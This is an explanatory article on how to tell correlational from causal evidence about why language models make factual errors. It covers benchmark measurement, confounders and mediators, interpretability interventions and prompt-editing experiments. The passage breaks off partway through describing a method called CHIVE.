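# Correlational and causal evidence for why language models make errors

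## What it means to explain a language model's errors

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts a large body of existing text well, a stage called pretraining. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly and some wrongly, and researchers often call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Error rates vary with the topic and format of the question. A model may do well on questions about people but badly on questions about dates, or well on open questions but badly on true/false ones.

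Researchers study why a language model makes errors through observation and experiment. They can sort the model's answers into groups and compare error rates, which gives correlational evidence, but a pattern in those rates often doesn't explain the errors. To get causal evidence, they change one thing, hold the rest as steady as possible, and check whether the errors change.

### Measuring an error rate

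An error rate is the share of a model's answers that a grader marks as wrong, over a stated set of questions and repeated samples. The rate can change if the model, the grader, the questions or the sampling changes.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions with one agreed answer each. A second language model compares every reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 36.1% of the questions wrong and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 60.8% wrong. Most of this gap exists because Claude left 35% of the questions unattempted and GPT-4o only 1%. Among attempted questions, the error rates were about 56% and 61%.

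When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand, they disagreed with the automatic grader on only two. They also estimated that about 3% of the test's questions were faulty, for example because of ambiguous wording or sources that contradict each other. To find replies that the grader marks inconsistently, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had it mark each reply ten times. Approximate numbers were a recurring source of disagreement. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, so a reply of 8,333 United Nations volunteers counted as wrong when the reference answer was 8,282. After Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to the reference answers, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change to the model. Some of the reference dates were also more or less precise than the question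 required. A group of questions can therefore have a high error rate partly because the marking is harsher for those questions.

Repeated sampling deals with a different problem. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

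where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the luck of one attempt. Asking each question K times and averaging divides the variance of the luck by K. It does nothing about the other source of noise, which is the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts cuts it by more than two thirds. Past that point only more questions help.

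The questions in a test also have to differ from one another. Haas and colleagues counted 119 SimpleQA questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, about one in twelve of the test's date questions. A model that knows little about Colombian local history would seem to have trouble with dates in general. Miller recommends a correction for such clusters of related questions, which made the margin of error three times as wide on one popular test.

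Finally, a model's error rate depends on the questions it is asked. SimpleQA's writers kept a question only if at least one of four model answers to it was wrong, so error rates on the benchmark are high by design and don't predict errors in ordinary use well.

### What counts as a question type

A question type is a label for a group of questions, and people use the term in at least three senses.

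Explaining a language model's errors can mean attributing them to the form of the question. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, posed the same problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions. On 300 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, got 79.6% right in short-answer form and 69.7% right in multiple-choice form with five options.

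Questions can be classified by the kind of answer they call for. A date question is one whose correct answer is a date, and a person question is one whose correct answer is a person's name. Wei and colleagues report that 32.8% of the answers in SimpleQA are dates and 24.1% are people. The rest are numbers, places and other kinds of answer.

Explaining a model's errors can also mean identifying the subjects on which it makes them more often. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) sorted 400 real chat dialogues by topic. Hallucinations appeared in 40.8% of all the dialogues and 60% of those about dates, time and calendars.

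Two studies can both report on "date questions" and mean different things. One might group questions by answer type and include the SimpleQA question about the birth date of the Algerian painter Mohammed Racim, which is a question about art. Another might group them by subject and include a question about how many days lie between two holidays, whose answer is a number. The first question requires recall and the second requires arithmetic, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that is bad at one to be bad at the other.

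### Prediction claims and mechanism claims

*FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual database of facts, includes a test in which GPT-4o answered 34.2% of English questions about dates and periods wrongly. "Date questions are often answered wrongly" is a fair summary, and it is a prediction claim. On another such question from the same source, we should expect a wrong answer about a third of the time. A developer could use this to route date questions to a model with a search tool, since Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score almost perfectly on their test. The routing works whatever the reason for the errors.

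"The date form makes the model fail" is a claim about a mechanism, the chain of causes inside the model that leads from a prompt to a wrong answer. This is stronger than saying that the model makes more errors on questions that ask for dates. If the claim is true, rewriting a question so that it no longer asks for a date, while keeping the underlying fact, should reduce errors.

The error rate of 34.2% doesn't show why the errors occur, because different faults can raise it. Among the wrong answers that *FactNet* examined, 28% swapped one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and 34% confused one entity with a similarly named one. A model that has learned both of a painter's dates but gives the wrong one has a different fault from a model that mixes up two painters.

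Authors easily move from predicting errors to explaining what causes them, often within a sentence. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* suggests that weak temporal reasoning likely contributes to the 60% figure. Other researchers' work supports this suggestion, but the topic counts do not test it. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim. It used practice questions for an exam in Scrum, a method of organising software projects. Accuracy averaged 94.45% on single-answer multiple-choice questions and about 87.5% on true/false questions. The paper concludes that format influences performance even when the subject and scoring are fixed. This rules out differences in subject and scoring as explanations, but the true/false questions may still have tested finer points. The paper notes that a single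 restrictive word can reverse the answer to a true/false question.

### Observing a type and setting it

In plain words, the contrast is between two questions. How often does the model err on the questions that happen to be date questions? And how often would it err if someone took a question and made it into a date question, leaving everything else alone? In symbols these are

P(error | type = date) and P(error | do(type = date)).

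The vertical bar reads "given". The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention, an experiment that sets a suspected cause to a chosen value. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes do(X = x) as an ideal intervention that sets X to x, much as a randomised experiment would. The effect of asking for a date rather than a person is then

P(error | do(type = date)) − P(error | do(type = person)).

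A researcher can change a question's type while keeping the underlying fact the same. For example, one SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. Asking instead in which year Sugeno received the award changes the answer from a person to a year. Such edits rarely change only the question's type. Here the clues also change, because the new question contains Sugeno's name and no longer contains the year.

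The observed rate and the rate under intervention differ when there is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the suspected cause and the error rate, making them correlated even if neither causes the other. Obscurity is a likely confounder here. Test writers may find little to ask about an obscure town except when it was founded, and models make more errors on facts that were rare in their training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect more errors on rare facts. If one in five facts of some kind, such as birthdays, occurs just once in the training text, a newly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of all facts of that kind wrong.

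A mediator is a step between cause and effect. If asking for a date makes the model give an exact day, month and year, and that exactness causes the errors, then exactness is a mediator. A moderator changes the size of an effect. For example, asking for a date might increase errors a lot in a model that answers from memory and hardly at all in one that can search the web.

Mixing up confounders, mediators and moderators leads to bad experiments. Researchers want to hold a confounder fixed, but holding a mediator fixed would hide the effect they are studying. Ignoring a moderator makes two sound experiments appear to contradict each other. The signal is the property of the prompt or of the model's internal state that changes the error rate. The question type may be the signal, or it may only be correlated with it.

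### Two places to intervene

An experimenter can change the prompt, which is the text given to the model, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes layer by layer between the prompt and the next word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, similarly distinguish behavioural research, which studies only the model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic research, which examines the computation itself. Behavioural tests are fast and need few resources. Work on activations takes far more researcher time and computing, and it requires access to the model's internals.

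Much of the work on explaining errors begins with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the model's activations. For example, a probe might use the activations at layer 12 to predict whether the model is processing a question about dates. Used alone, a probe doesn't change anything in the model, so even an accurate one gives only correlational evidence.

Other tools change the model's activations. Ablation removes part of the activations, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces part of the activations with the value it takes on another prompt. For example, one could run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", overwrite the activations of layer 5 with those from "The Colosseum is in", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where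 α sets the strength.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to split a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers try to label it by looking at the text that activates it. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal role or may be illusory. If a feature activates on dates and is active during wrong answers, that is only correlational evidence. Researchers have to ablate the feature or steer with it to test whether it contributes to the errors.

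### Pearl's three levels

Pearl arranged causal questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply these levels to research on the internals of language models. They object that researchers routinely use evidence from one level to support claims that belong to a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

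At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), and tests whether a layer's activations h help predict y, meaning whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both h and the refusal. That concept would be a confounder inside the model.

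In an intervention, the researcher overwrites the layer's activations with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. If the rate changes, the researcher can conclude that intervening on this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may be able to produce the same behaviour. It also may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that people design to get past a model's refusals.

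A counterfactual question is about one particular case. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a given prompt, we can ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

The counterfactual level is separate from the level of intervention because an experiment can measure the average effect of a change without showing how many individual outcomes it alters. Suppose an experimenter words half of a question set, chosen at random, to call for dates and the other half to call for persons, and finds error rates of 30% and 20%. The average effect is 10 percentage points. But the share of questions that the date wording turns from right to wrong could be anything from 10% to 30%, because the date wording may also turn some questions from wrong to right. *Bounding Causal Effects and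 Counterfactuals* deals with ranges like this. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) uses a similar distinction to assign each causal quantity to a level, according to whether it requires the separate distributions of outcomes, their joint distribution or information about individuals.

Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a single activation in a language model by rerunning the same prompt with the same random numbers and altering only that activation. Medicine has no equivalent test, because a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable, because they require a model of everything that stays fixed while one thing changes. This seems too strict for claims about a single activation. It is a real difficulty for claims about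 a concept, such as "had the model not taken this request as harmful", because nobody can say for certain which activations make up the concept. Joshi and colleagues also list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

### Naming the estimand

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand of each claim, meaning the exact quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed perfectly. For a probe, the estimand is how well a property can be read from the activations, while for steering it is how much the output changes when the activations are altered. Either quantity can be large while the other is zero.

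The claim "date questions cause errors" does not specify which quantity to estimate. It could refer to the gap in error rate between SimpleQA's date questions and its person questions, which is an association. It could refer to the average change in one model's error rate when a researcher turns a stated set of person questions into date questions about the same facts. Or it could refer to the change in error rate after ablating an SAE feature that someone has labelled "dates". Finding no difference for one of these quantities would not show that the others are zero.

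An explanation must name the quantity being estimated, and the evidence must determine its value. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable when the available evidence rules out the competing values. Even a probe that predicts refusal perfectly does not identify the effect of changing the activations it reads.

Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often authors' wording goes beyond what their methods support. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording could be read as causally stronger than the method justifies. Typical cases described a probing result as showing that "the model encodes" a property, or a patching result as identifying "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure is rough, because seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately, and it falls to 47% if some of the phrasing is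 treated as mere convention. Joshi and colleagues also stress that loose wording does not make the underlying findings wrong.

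## What a correlation between question type and error rate shows

An invented example shows how a question type can predict errors without causing them.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 800 questions, half asking for a date and half for a person. The model gets 160 of the 400 date questions wrong (40%) and 80 of the 400 person questions (20%). The gap of 20 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is only about 6 points either way. But this correlation alone doesn't show that asking for a date makes the model fail.

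### Holding rarity fixed

The researcher now labels the entity in each question, such as a town or a painter, as rare or common in the model's training text. Of the date questions, 300 are about rare entities and 100 are about common ones. Of the person questions, 100 are about rare entities and 300 are about common ones.

| | Rare entities | Common entities | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date questions | 150 of 300 wrong (50%) | 10 of 100 wrong (10%) | 160 of 400 wrong (40%) |
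| Person questions | 50 of 100 wrong (50%) | 30 of 300 wrong (10%) | 80 of 400 wrong (20%) |

Among rare entities, the model fails on half the questions of either type. Among common entities, it fails on a tenth of either type. The overall rates differ only because the two types contain different mixtures:

date: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%

person: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

To compare the types fairly, the researcher gives both the same mixture. Half of all 800 questions concern rare entities, so each type gets weights of one half. This is the adjustment formula:

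P(error | do(type = t)) = Σ_r P(error | type = t, rarity = r) × P(rarity = r)

The weighted error rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% for both dates and persons, so the gap disappears. If rarity is the only confounder, as the example assumes, rewording the date questions to ask for people connected with the same entities would leave their error rate at 40%.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of calculation in a setting they fully controlled, in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They trained language models on strings generated from small artificial grammars and tested how well a model learns one part of a grammar as examples of that part become more frequent. In the correlational version, they drew many training sets and recorded how many examples each happened to contain. In the causal version, they fixed the number of examples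 without changing the mix of grammars. The two versions gave different results in all three experiments, and in one of them the trend reversed. Grammars that naturally produce few examples of the part being tested tend to be unusual in other ways, so selecting training sets with few examples also selects unusual grammars. In the same way, selecting date questions in the invented test also selects rare entities.

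Adjusting for another variable can also reverse the sign of an effect in work on deployed systems. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured how closely AI agents keep to the same course of action when a task is given in another language. Shorter records of an agent's actions scored higher, and length accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores. Once the groups had the same mix of lengths, two of the measured effects changed sign.

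### Other ways a type can track errors

Rarity and guessing are among the things that can link a question type to errors. A model that knows nothing will get about half of yes/no questions right by guessing, but almost none of the open questions. In *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) report that LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered 72.8% of the yes/no questions in the Mintaka dataset, 63.2% of those answered by a string of text, 59.7% of those answered by a date, 55.1% of those answered by an entity and 40.1% of those answered by a number.

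To test for guessing, one can subtract its expected contribution. If a model knows a share κ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, its share of correct answers is c = κ + (1 − κ)g, so

κ = (c − g) / (1 − g).

With g = 0.5, 72.8% accuracy on yes/no questions corresponds to knowing about 46% of the answers. For entity questions, g is close to zero, so the estimate stays at 55%. Yes/no questions had the lowest error rate of the five types, but after this correction they look harder than entity questions. The formula is crude, since a model may half-know an answer or lean towards "yes", but it shows how much of a format's advantage could come from guessing.

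On Mintaka, LLaMA-3-8B did slightly better on dates than on entities, contrary to the usual impression that models do worse on dates. *FactNet*, however, found facts about time to be among the most error-prone for GPT-4o. The association between dates and errors evidently depends on the test and the model.

Faulty answer keys raise the error rate of whichever question type has more of them. Seo and colleagues give an example from ParaRel, a dataset of short factual prompts, which asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but a model that gives either answer is marked wrong. Questions about people's fields of work will therefore look harder for the model than they are. Such faults can be common. When Haas and colleagues checked the non-numeric answers in a set of 1,218 SimpleQA questions, they removed 101 questions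 because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. Someone can test for faulty keys by rechecking a random sample from each question type without seeing the model's answers. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong would be a mistake, because corrections could then only lower the error rate.

Subject matter could also explain the correlation. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on trivia questions and found that all of them failed on the same 4.2% of questions overall, but on only 0.6% of the history questions. If date questions come mostly from history and person questions mostly from sport, a difference between subjects will look like a difference between types. Comparing the types within each subject tests this, and comparing them on questions about the same entity tests it more strictly. However, a subject is also only a label. Among the trivia questions about people,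 the models did especially badly on particular topics, including the French writer Maxime Chattam and the tennis player Maria Sharapova, so "people" explains those errors no better than "date" would.

Difficulty is harder to test because it has to be measured independently of the model's errors. Defining difficult questions as those the model gets wrong would be circular. One option is to count the steps a question needs. Haas and colleagues labelled 7.3% of their questions as multi-step, such as one asking for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, and a comparison of question types could exclude these. Another option is to use human success rates, but different things make questions hard for people and for models. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared the two on Japanese quiz questions. Models did much worse when the answer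 had no Wikipedia entry, while people were largely unaffected. Models also did relatively badly when the answer was a numeral.

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends partly on its wrong options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed how famous the wrong options were, which caused large swings in accuracy. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. A test that offers famous wrong names in its questions about people would therefore make that type of question look hard.

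A researcher can test the effect of rarity by stratifying, as in the invented example, but should first check that rarity matters for the model in question. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 600 entities and measured each one's popularity by its number of statements in Wikidata, a public database. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of claims that were wrong fell from 63% for the least popular group to 52% for the most popular. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 31% to 38%, although the model also produced more of the facts it should have for the popular group. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts extracted from GPT-4.1 and found that accuracy was no lower for obscure entities. Results like these may not carry over to a test with set questions, because a model that can state any facts about an entity can omit those it would get wrong.

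Finally, the way test writers choose questions can create a gap between two types that the model gets wrong equally often. In another invented example, a model gets 20% of answers wrong on both date and person questions. It has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any date question, but it always fails on the same fifth of the person questions and never fails on the rest. The test writers try each question four times and keep it if the model fails at least once. They keep about 59% of the date questions, since 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59, and the model still fails on 20% of new attempts at them. They keep only the fifth of the person questions that the model always fails, so its error rate is now 100% on person questions, 80 percentage points higher than on date questions.

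Real benchmarks use milder versions of such filters. When several SimpleQA questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues kept one that three leading models had all answered wrongly, if any. They also favoured hard questions when balancing the answer types. To test whether selection affects the gap, a researcher can measure it on the unfiltered questions or on a new random sample from the same sources. Testing a model that was not used in the filtering is a weaker check, because models often fail on the same questions.

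### How much the question alone predicts

Seo and colleagues tried to measure how much such patterns contribute to hallucination prediction, in which a classifier predicts, before a model answers, whether the answer will be wrong. Several earlier studies had trained probes on a model's activations and reported good results, which some researchers took as evidence that a model has a kind of self-awareness about what it knows. Seo and colleagues object that a probe could succeed by recognising the kind of question.

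They call the clues in the question shortcuts. Question type is one, since a classifier that has learned to spot yes/no questions can predict "correct" for all of them. Another is the domain, or subject area. In ParaRel, LLaMA-3-8B's success rate was close to zero in some domains and close to 100% in others, so identifying the domain makes the result much easier to predict. Besides faulty keys, they list questions with no definite answer, such as "What color do you like?", questions whose answer changes with time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", and complex questions. They doubt that anyone could find every shortcut by hand.

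Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), doesn't require a list of shortcuts. It works as follows:

1. LLaMA-3-8B answers each question, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong.
2. A separate model called sBERT converts the text of the question into a list of numbers. It has 22.7 million parameters against LLaMA's 8 billion, so it can register what a question is about but can store very little factual knowledge.
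3. A classifier learns to predict LLaMA's right and wrong answers from sBERT's numbers alone. Its score on new questions is the AQE.
4. A second classifier of the same design learns to make the same prediction from LLaMA's own activations. Its score minus the AQE estimates what information about LLaMA itself contributes.

The main score is AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The table shows three datasets, each in its original form and in a controlled form that tests the classifiers on domains absent from their training data. The controlled form of Mintaka also leaves out yes/no and number questions. Explain consists of requests to explain a named person, work or event. The last column is the number of points above 50 scored using question text, divided by the number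 of points above 50 scored using LLaMA's activations.

| Dataset | From LLaMA's activations | From question text alone (AQE) | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 88.8 | 82.6 | 84% |
| ParaRel, controlled | 70.3 | 57.6 | 37% |
| Mintaka | 77.1 | 66.7 | 62% |
| Mintaka, controlled | 72.8 | 61.6 | 51% |
| Explain | 84.7 | 69.4 | 56% |
| Explain, controlled | 68.6 | 61.9 | 64% |

A classifier that sees only the question text achieves more than half of the apparent success on the original datasets, and most of it on ParaRel. Results on ParaRel were similar for a larger, 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with scores of 89.9 from activations and 86.0 from text. The Explain prompts differ only in the name, so the text-only classifier can only be using the name and what sort of thing it refers to.

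For another dataset, HotpotQA, Seo and colleagues also report success rates of 68% on questions that need a chain of facts and 85% on comparisons between two things. Both are far above their overall rate of 33% for the same model and dataset, so the Mintaka rates are a safer guide.

The subtraction in the last step assumes that information about the question and information about the model don't overlap, which is doubtful. The text-only classifier is trained on LLaMA's record of right and wrong answers, so it may learn that LLaMA often gets questions about a topic such as Belgian politics wrong, which is a fact about the model as much as about the question. A high AQE also doesn't show that the question's type causes errors. In the invented example, a classifier that used only whether a question asked for a date or a person would reach an AUROC of about 62, even though the type has no effect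 on errors.

### Confounders that nobody measured

Removing the known shortcuts did not bring the AQE down to 50. On Mintaka, the text-only classifier still scored 61.6 after Seo and colleagues removed the shortcuts based on question type and domain. Something else in the questions still predicted errors, and the researchers say they have not identified it.

Any adjustment for measured confounders can miss unmeasured ones. The formula gives the right answer in the invented example because the example stipulates that rarity is the only confounder. In a real test, date questions might also demand more precision or come from less careful question writers. Comparing questions of similar rarity would not remove those differences.

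A confounder can still bias a comparison after the researcher adjusts for it if it was measured poorly. Suppose that the labels in the invented example are wrong for one entity in five, at random. The group labelled rare then contains 260 date questions, of which 240 really concern rare entities, and 140 person questions, of which only 80 do. In this group the error rate is 46.9% for date questions and 32.9% for person questions. In the group labelled common, the rates are 27.1% and 13.1%. After adjusting for rarity, the researcher still finds a gap of 14 points, all of it spurious. Real measures of rarity are also imperfect, since Wikipedia page views and the number of Wikidata statements only roughly track how often an entity appeared in a model's training data.

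Collecting more questions doesn't help, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove a related result for logs of language model use. Users who choose one model may differ from those who choose another in ways that also affect their ratings of the answers. A small randomised experiment, combined with a simulator that replays the models on stored requests, is enough to recover the causal comparison. The large log can then make the estimate more precise, but it doesn't help make the comparison valid.

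### When adjusting does harm

Adjusting for every available variable can remove a real effect. Suppose the invented test instead uses 400 entities and asks about each of them twice, once for a date and once for a person. Both question types now cover the same entities, so the entities' rarity can't be a confounder. But the facts may still differ in rarity. Say that the training text seldom gives the date for 300 of the entities and the person for 100 of them, and that the model gets 50% of rare facts and 10% of common facts wrong.

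The results are identical to those in the earlier table, but in this case asking for a date does raise the error rate by 20 points, because the date is more often the rarer fact. Rarity is a mediator, so a researcher who holds it fixed will wrongly report no effect. The table isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The researcher also has to know how the test writers chose the questions, and whether rarity was determined before the question type or results from it.

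In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can also answer four differently worded questions about it. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

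Multiplying the rates shows that the model knew about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones, a gap of 24 points. Comparing only encoded facts holds one mediator, encoding, fixed and reduces the gap to 21 points. This comparison is right for Calderon and colleagues, who want to know whether rare facts are harder to recall once the model has stored them. But it underestimates the total effect of rarity, probably by more for small models such as Gemma3-4B, which fail to encode many more of the rare facts.

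### What the correlation is still good for

A forecast based on question type fails if the mix of questions within that type changes. In the original invented example, 40% of answers to date questions are wrong, but the error rate would be 20% if only a quarter of the date questions concerned rare entities.

In the controlled rows of Seo and colleagues' results, the score from LLaMA's activations on ParaRel shows a drop of this kind, from 88.8 to 70.3 on unfamiliar domains. A simpler predictor told the model to answer in one word and used only the probability it gave to its leading candidates for the start of the answer. This predictor scored 69.2 on the original questions and 73.1 on the unfamiliar domains. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes trained to detect errors carried over only between tasks that need similar skills. *Representation-based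 Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends testing a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, and comparing it with naive classifiers that use only features of the dataset.

Correlations also help researchers decide which answers to check. If the researcher in the invented example can check only half of the 800 answers, checking the date questions will find 160 of the 240 errors, whereas a random half would contain about 120. Checking the questions about rare entities would find 200, but question type may be easier to label.

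Correlations can also suggest hypotheses, especially when they appear in one setting but not another. Calderon and colleagues asked about the same facts in both directions, for example where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. Most models did worse when the question reversed the order in which the source text introduced the two names. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. A model that can recognise an answer has presumably learned the connection, which suggests that the errors come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

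It also helps to separate errors that a different prompt can fix from errors that persist. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had answered wrongly and asked them again with about ten paraphrases and varied instructions. For 62% of the questions, at least one version produced a correct answer. For 36%, the model stayed confidently wrong throughout. Two question types could have the same error rate but quite different shares of these two kinds of error, and a researcher who compared only the error rates would have no reason to suspect different causes.

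## Testing a cause by editing the prompt

Editing the prompt avoids much of the problem of unmeasured confounders, because the researcher compares each question with an altered version of itself. The subject, the rarity of the entity and the quality of the answer key stay the same unless the edit changes them.

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one property. The researcher samples several answers to each prompt, grades them by the same rules, and subtracts one error rate from the other. The average difference over many pairs estimates the property's effect on errors.

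In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) built such pairs from yes/no questions about cause and effect. In a question about smoking and cancer, they replaced "smoking" with X1 and "cancer" with X2, and kept the probabilities, connecting words and correct answer the same. A model that works from the stated probabilities should do equally well on both versions. Five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters averaged 61.8% correct on questions about interventions with the original words and 54.2% with the placeholders.

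The familiar words seem to have helped, but placeholders might also make any question harder to follow. Yu and Zhou's argument for ruling this out is weak. Placeholders made no difference on questions about plain association, but the models got only 50.8% of those right to begin with, which is about what guessing gives, so placeholders could hardly have lowered their accuracy. Questions that already used made-up words are a better control. Replacing these words with placeholders removes no familiar word, and it changed average accuracy by almost nothing. This supports Yu and Zhou's reading, provided the models were doing better than guessing on the made-up words.

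### Why text resists a clean edit

Editing one property of a question usually changes others, such as its clues, its length or how familiar its wording is, as in the example of Michio Sugeno's award.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls every such edit a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology for a treatment that bundles several changes together. For example, a researcher who wants to vary a patient's gender in a medical question could swap the pronouns or write "patient gender: female". The model may respond differently to each version, so "the effect of gender" has no single value independent of the wording.

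The researcher can define the edit so narrowly that only one wording fits, or try many wordings and check whether the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues prefer to test whether the edit has a larger effect than a harmless change of about the same size.

### The paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped the gender words in one test, and in another they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the rewording, a difference well within chance. The gender swap result is therefore not good evidence of gender bias in this model. For a 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

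The reworded version is a paraphrase baseline, and it works rather like a placebo. To build it, Yang and colleagues count the share of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) that the targeted edit changes. They then have another language model paraphrase the original until it has changed about the same share. Where a gender swap altered one token out of 58, for example, the paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". For each prompt they compute

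Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″),

where p_i is the original prompt, p_i′ is the targeted edit, p_i″ is the paraphrase, and d measures how far the model's answer probabilities move. If the average of Δ_i is not clearly above zero, there is no evidence that the edit did more than rewording would. The sizes have to match because larger rewordings change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%.

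Yang and colleagues used this baseline to revisit an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all of them for adding colourful language with the smaller model. When they used a weaker baseline, repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 no longer did when compared with paraphrases. Differences between the two statistical tests may explain some of that drop.

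They also ran a positive control, a case where the edit is known to matter, to check that the method could detect an effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

Anyone studying errors should compare error rates as well as counts of changed answers, because two prompt edits can change the same number of answers but affect the error rate differently. Suppose a model gets 120 of 400 questions wrong. A targeted edit turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, while a paraphrase changes 30 in each direction. Both change 60 answers, but the targeted edit raises the error rate from 30% to 35% and the paraphrase leaves it at 30%.

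The direction of the change in a model's answers mattered in one of Yang and colleagues' own experiments. They swapped the gender in 4,472 short biographies and asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about half a unit on average, far more than chance would explain.

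This casts some doubt on another of their null results. In a set of yes/no decisions about people, describing someone as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but no demographic change moved the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. Those tests measured the size of each shift without its direction, so they could have missed a consistent shift in one direction if paraphrases moved the answers just as far in both directions.

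### Searching for the property that matters

Yang and colleagues test properties chosen in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from an unexpected answer and search for whatever in the prompt produced it. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works mostly on prompts from real conversations with chatbots:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
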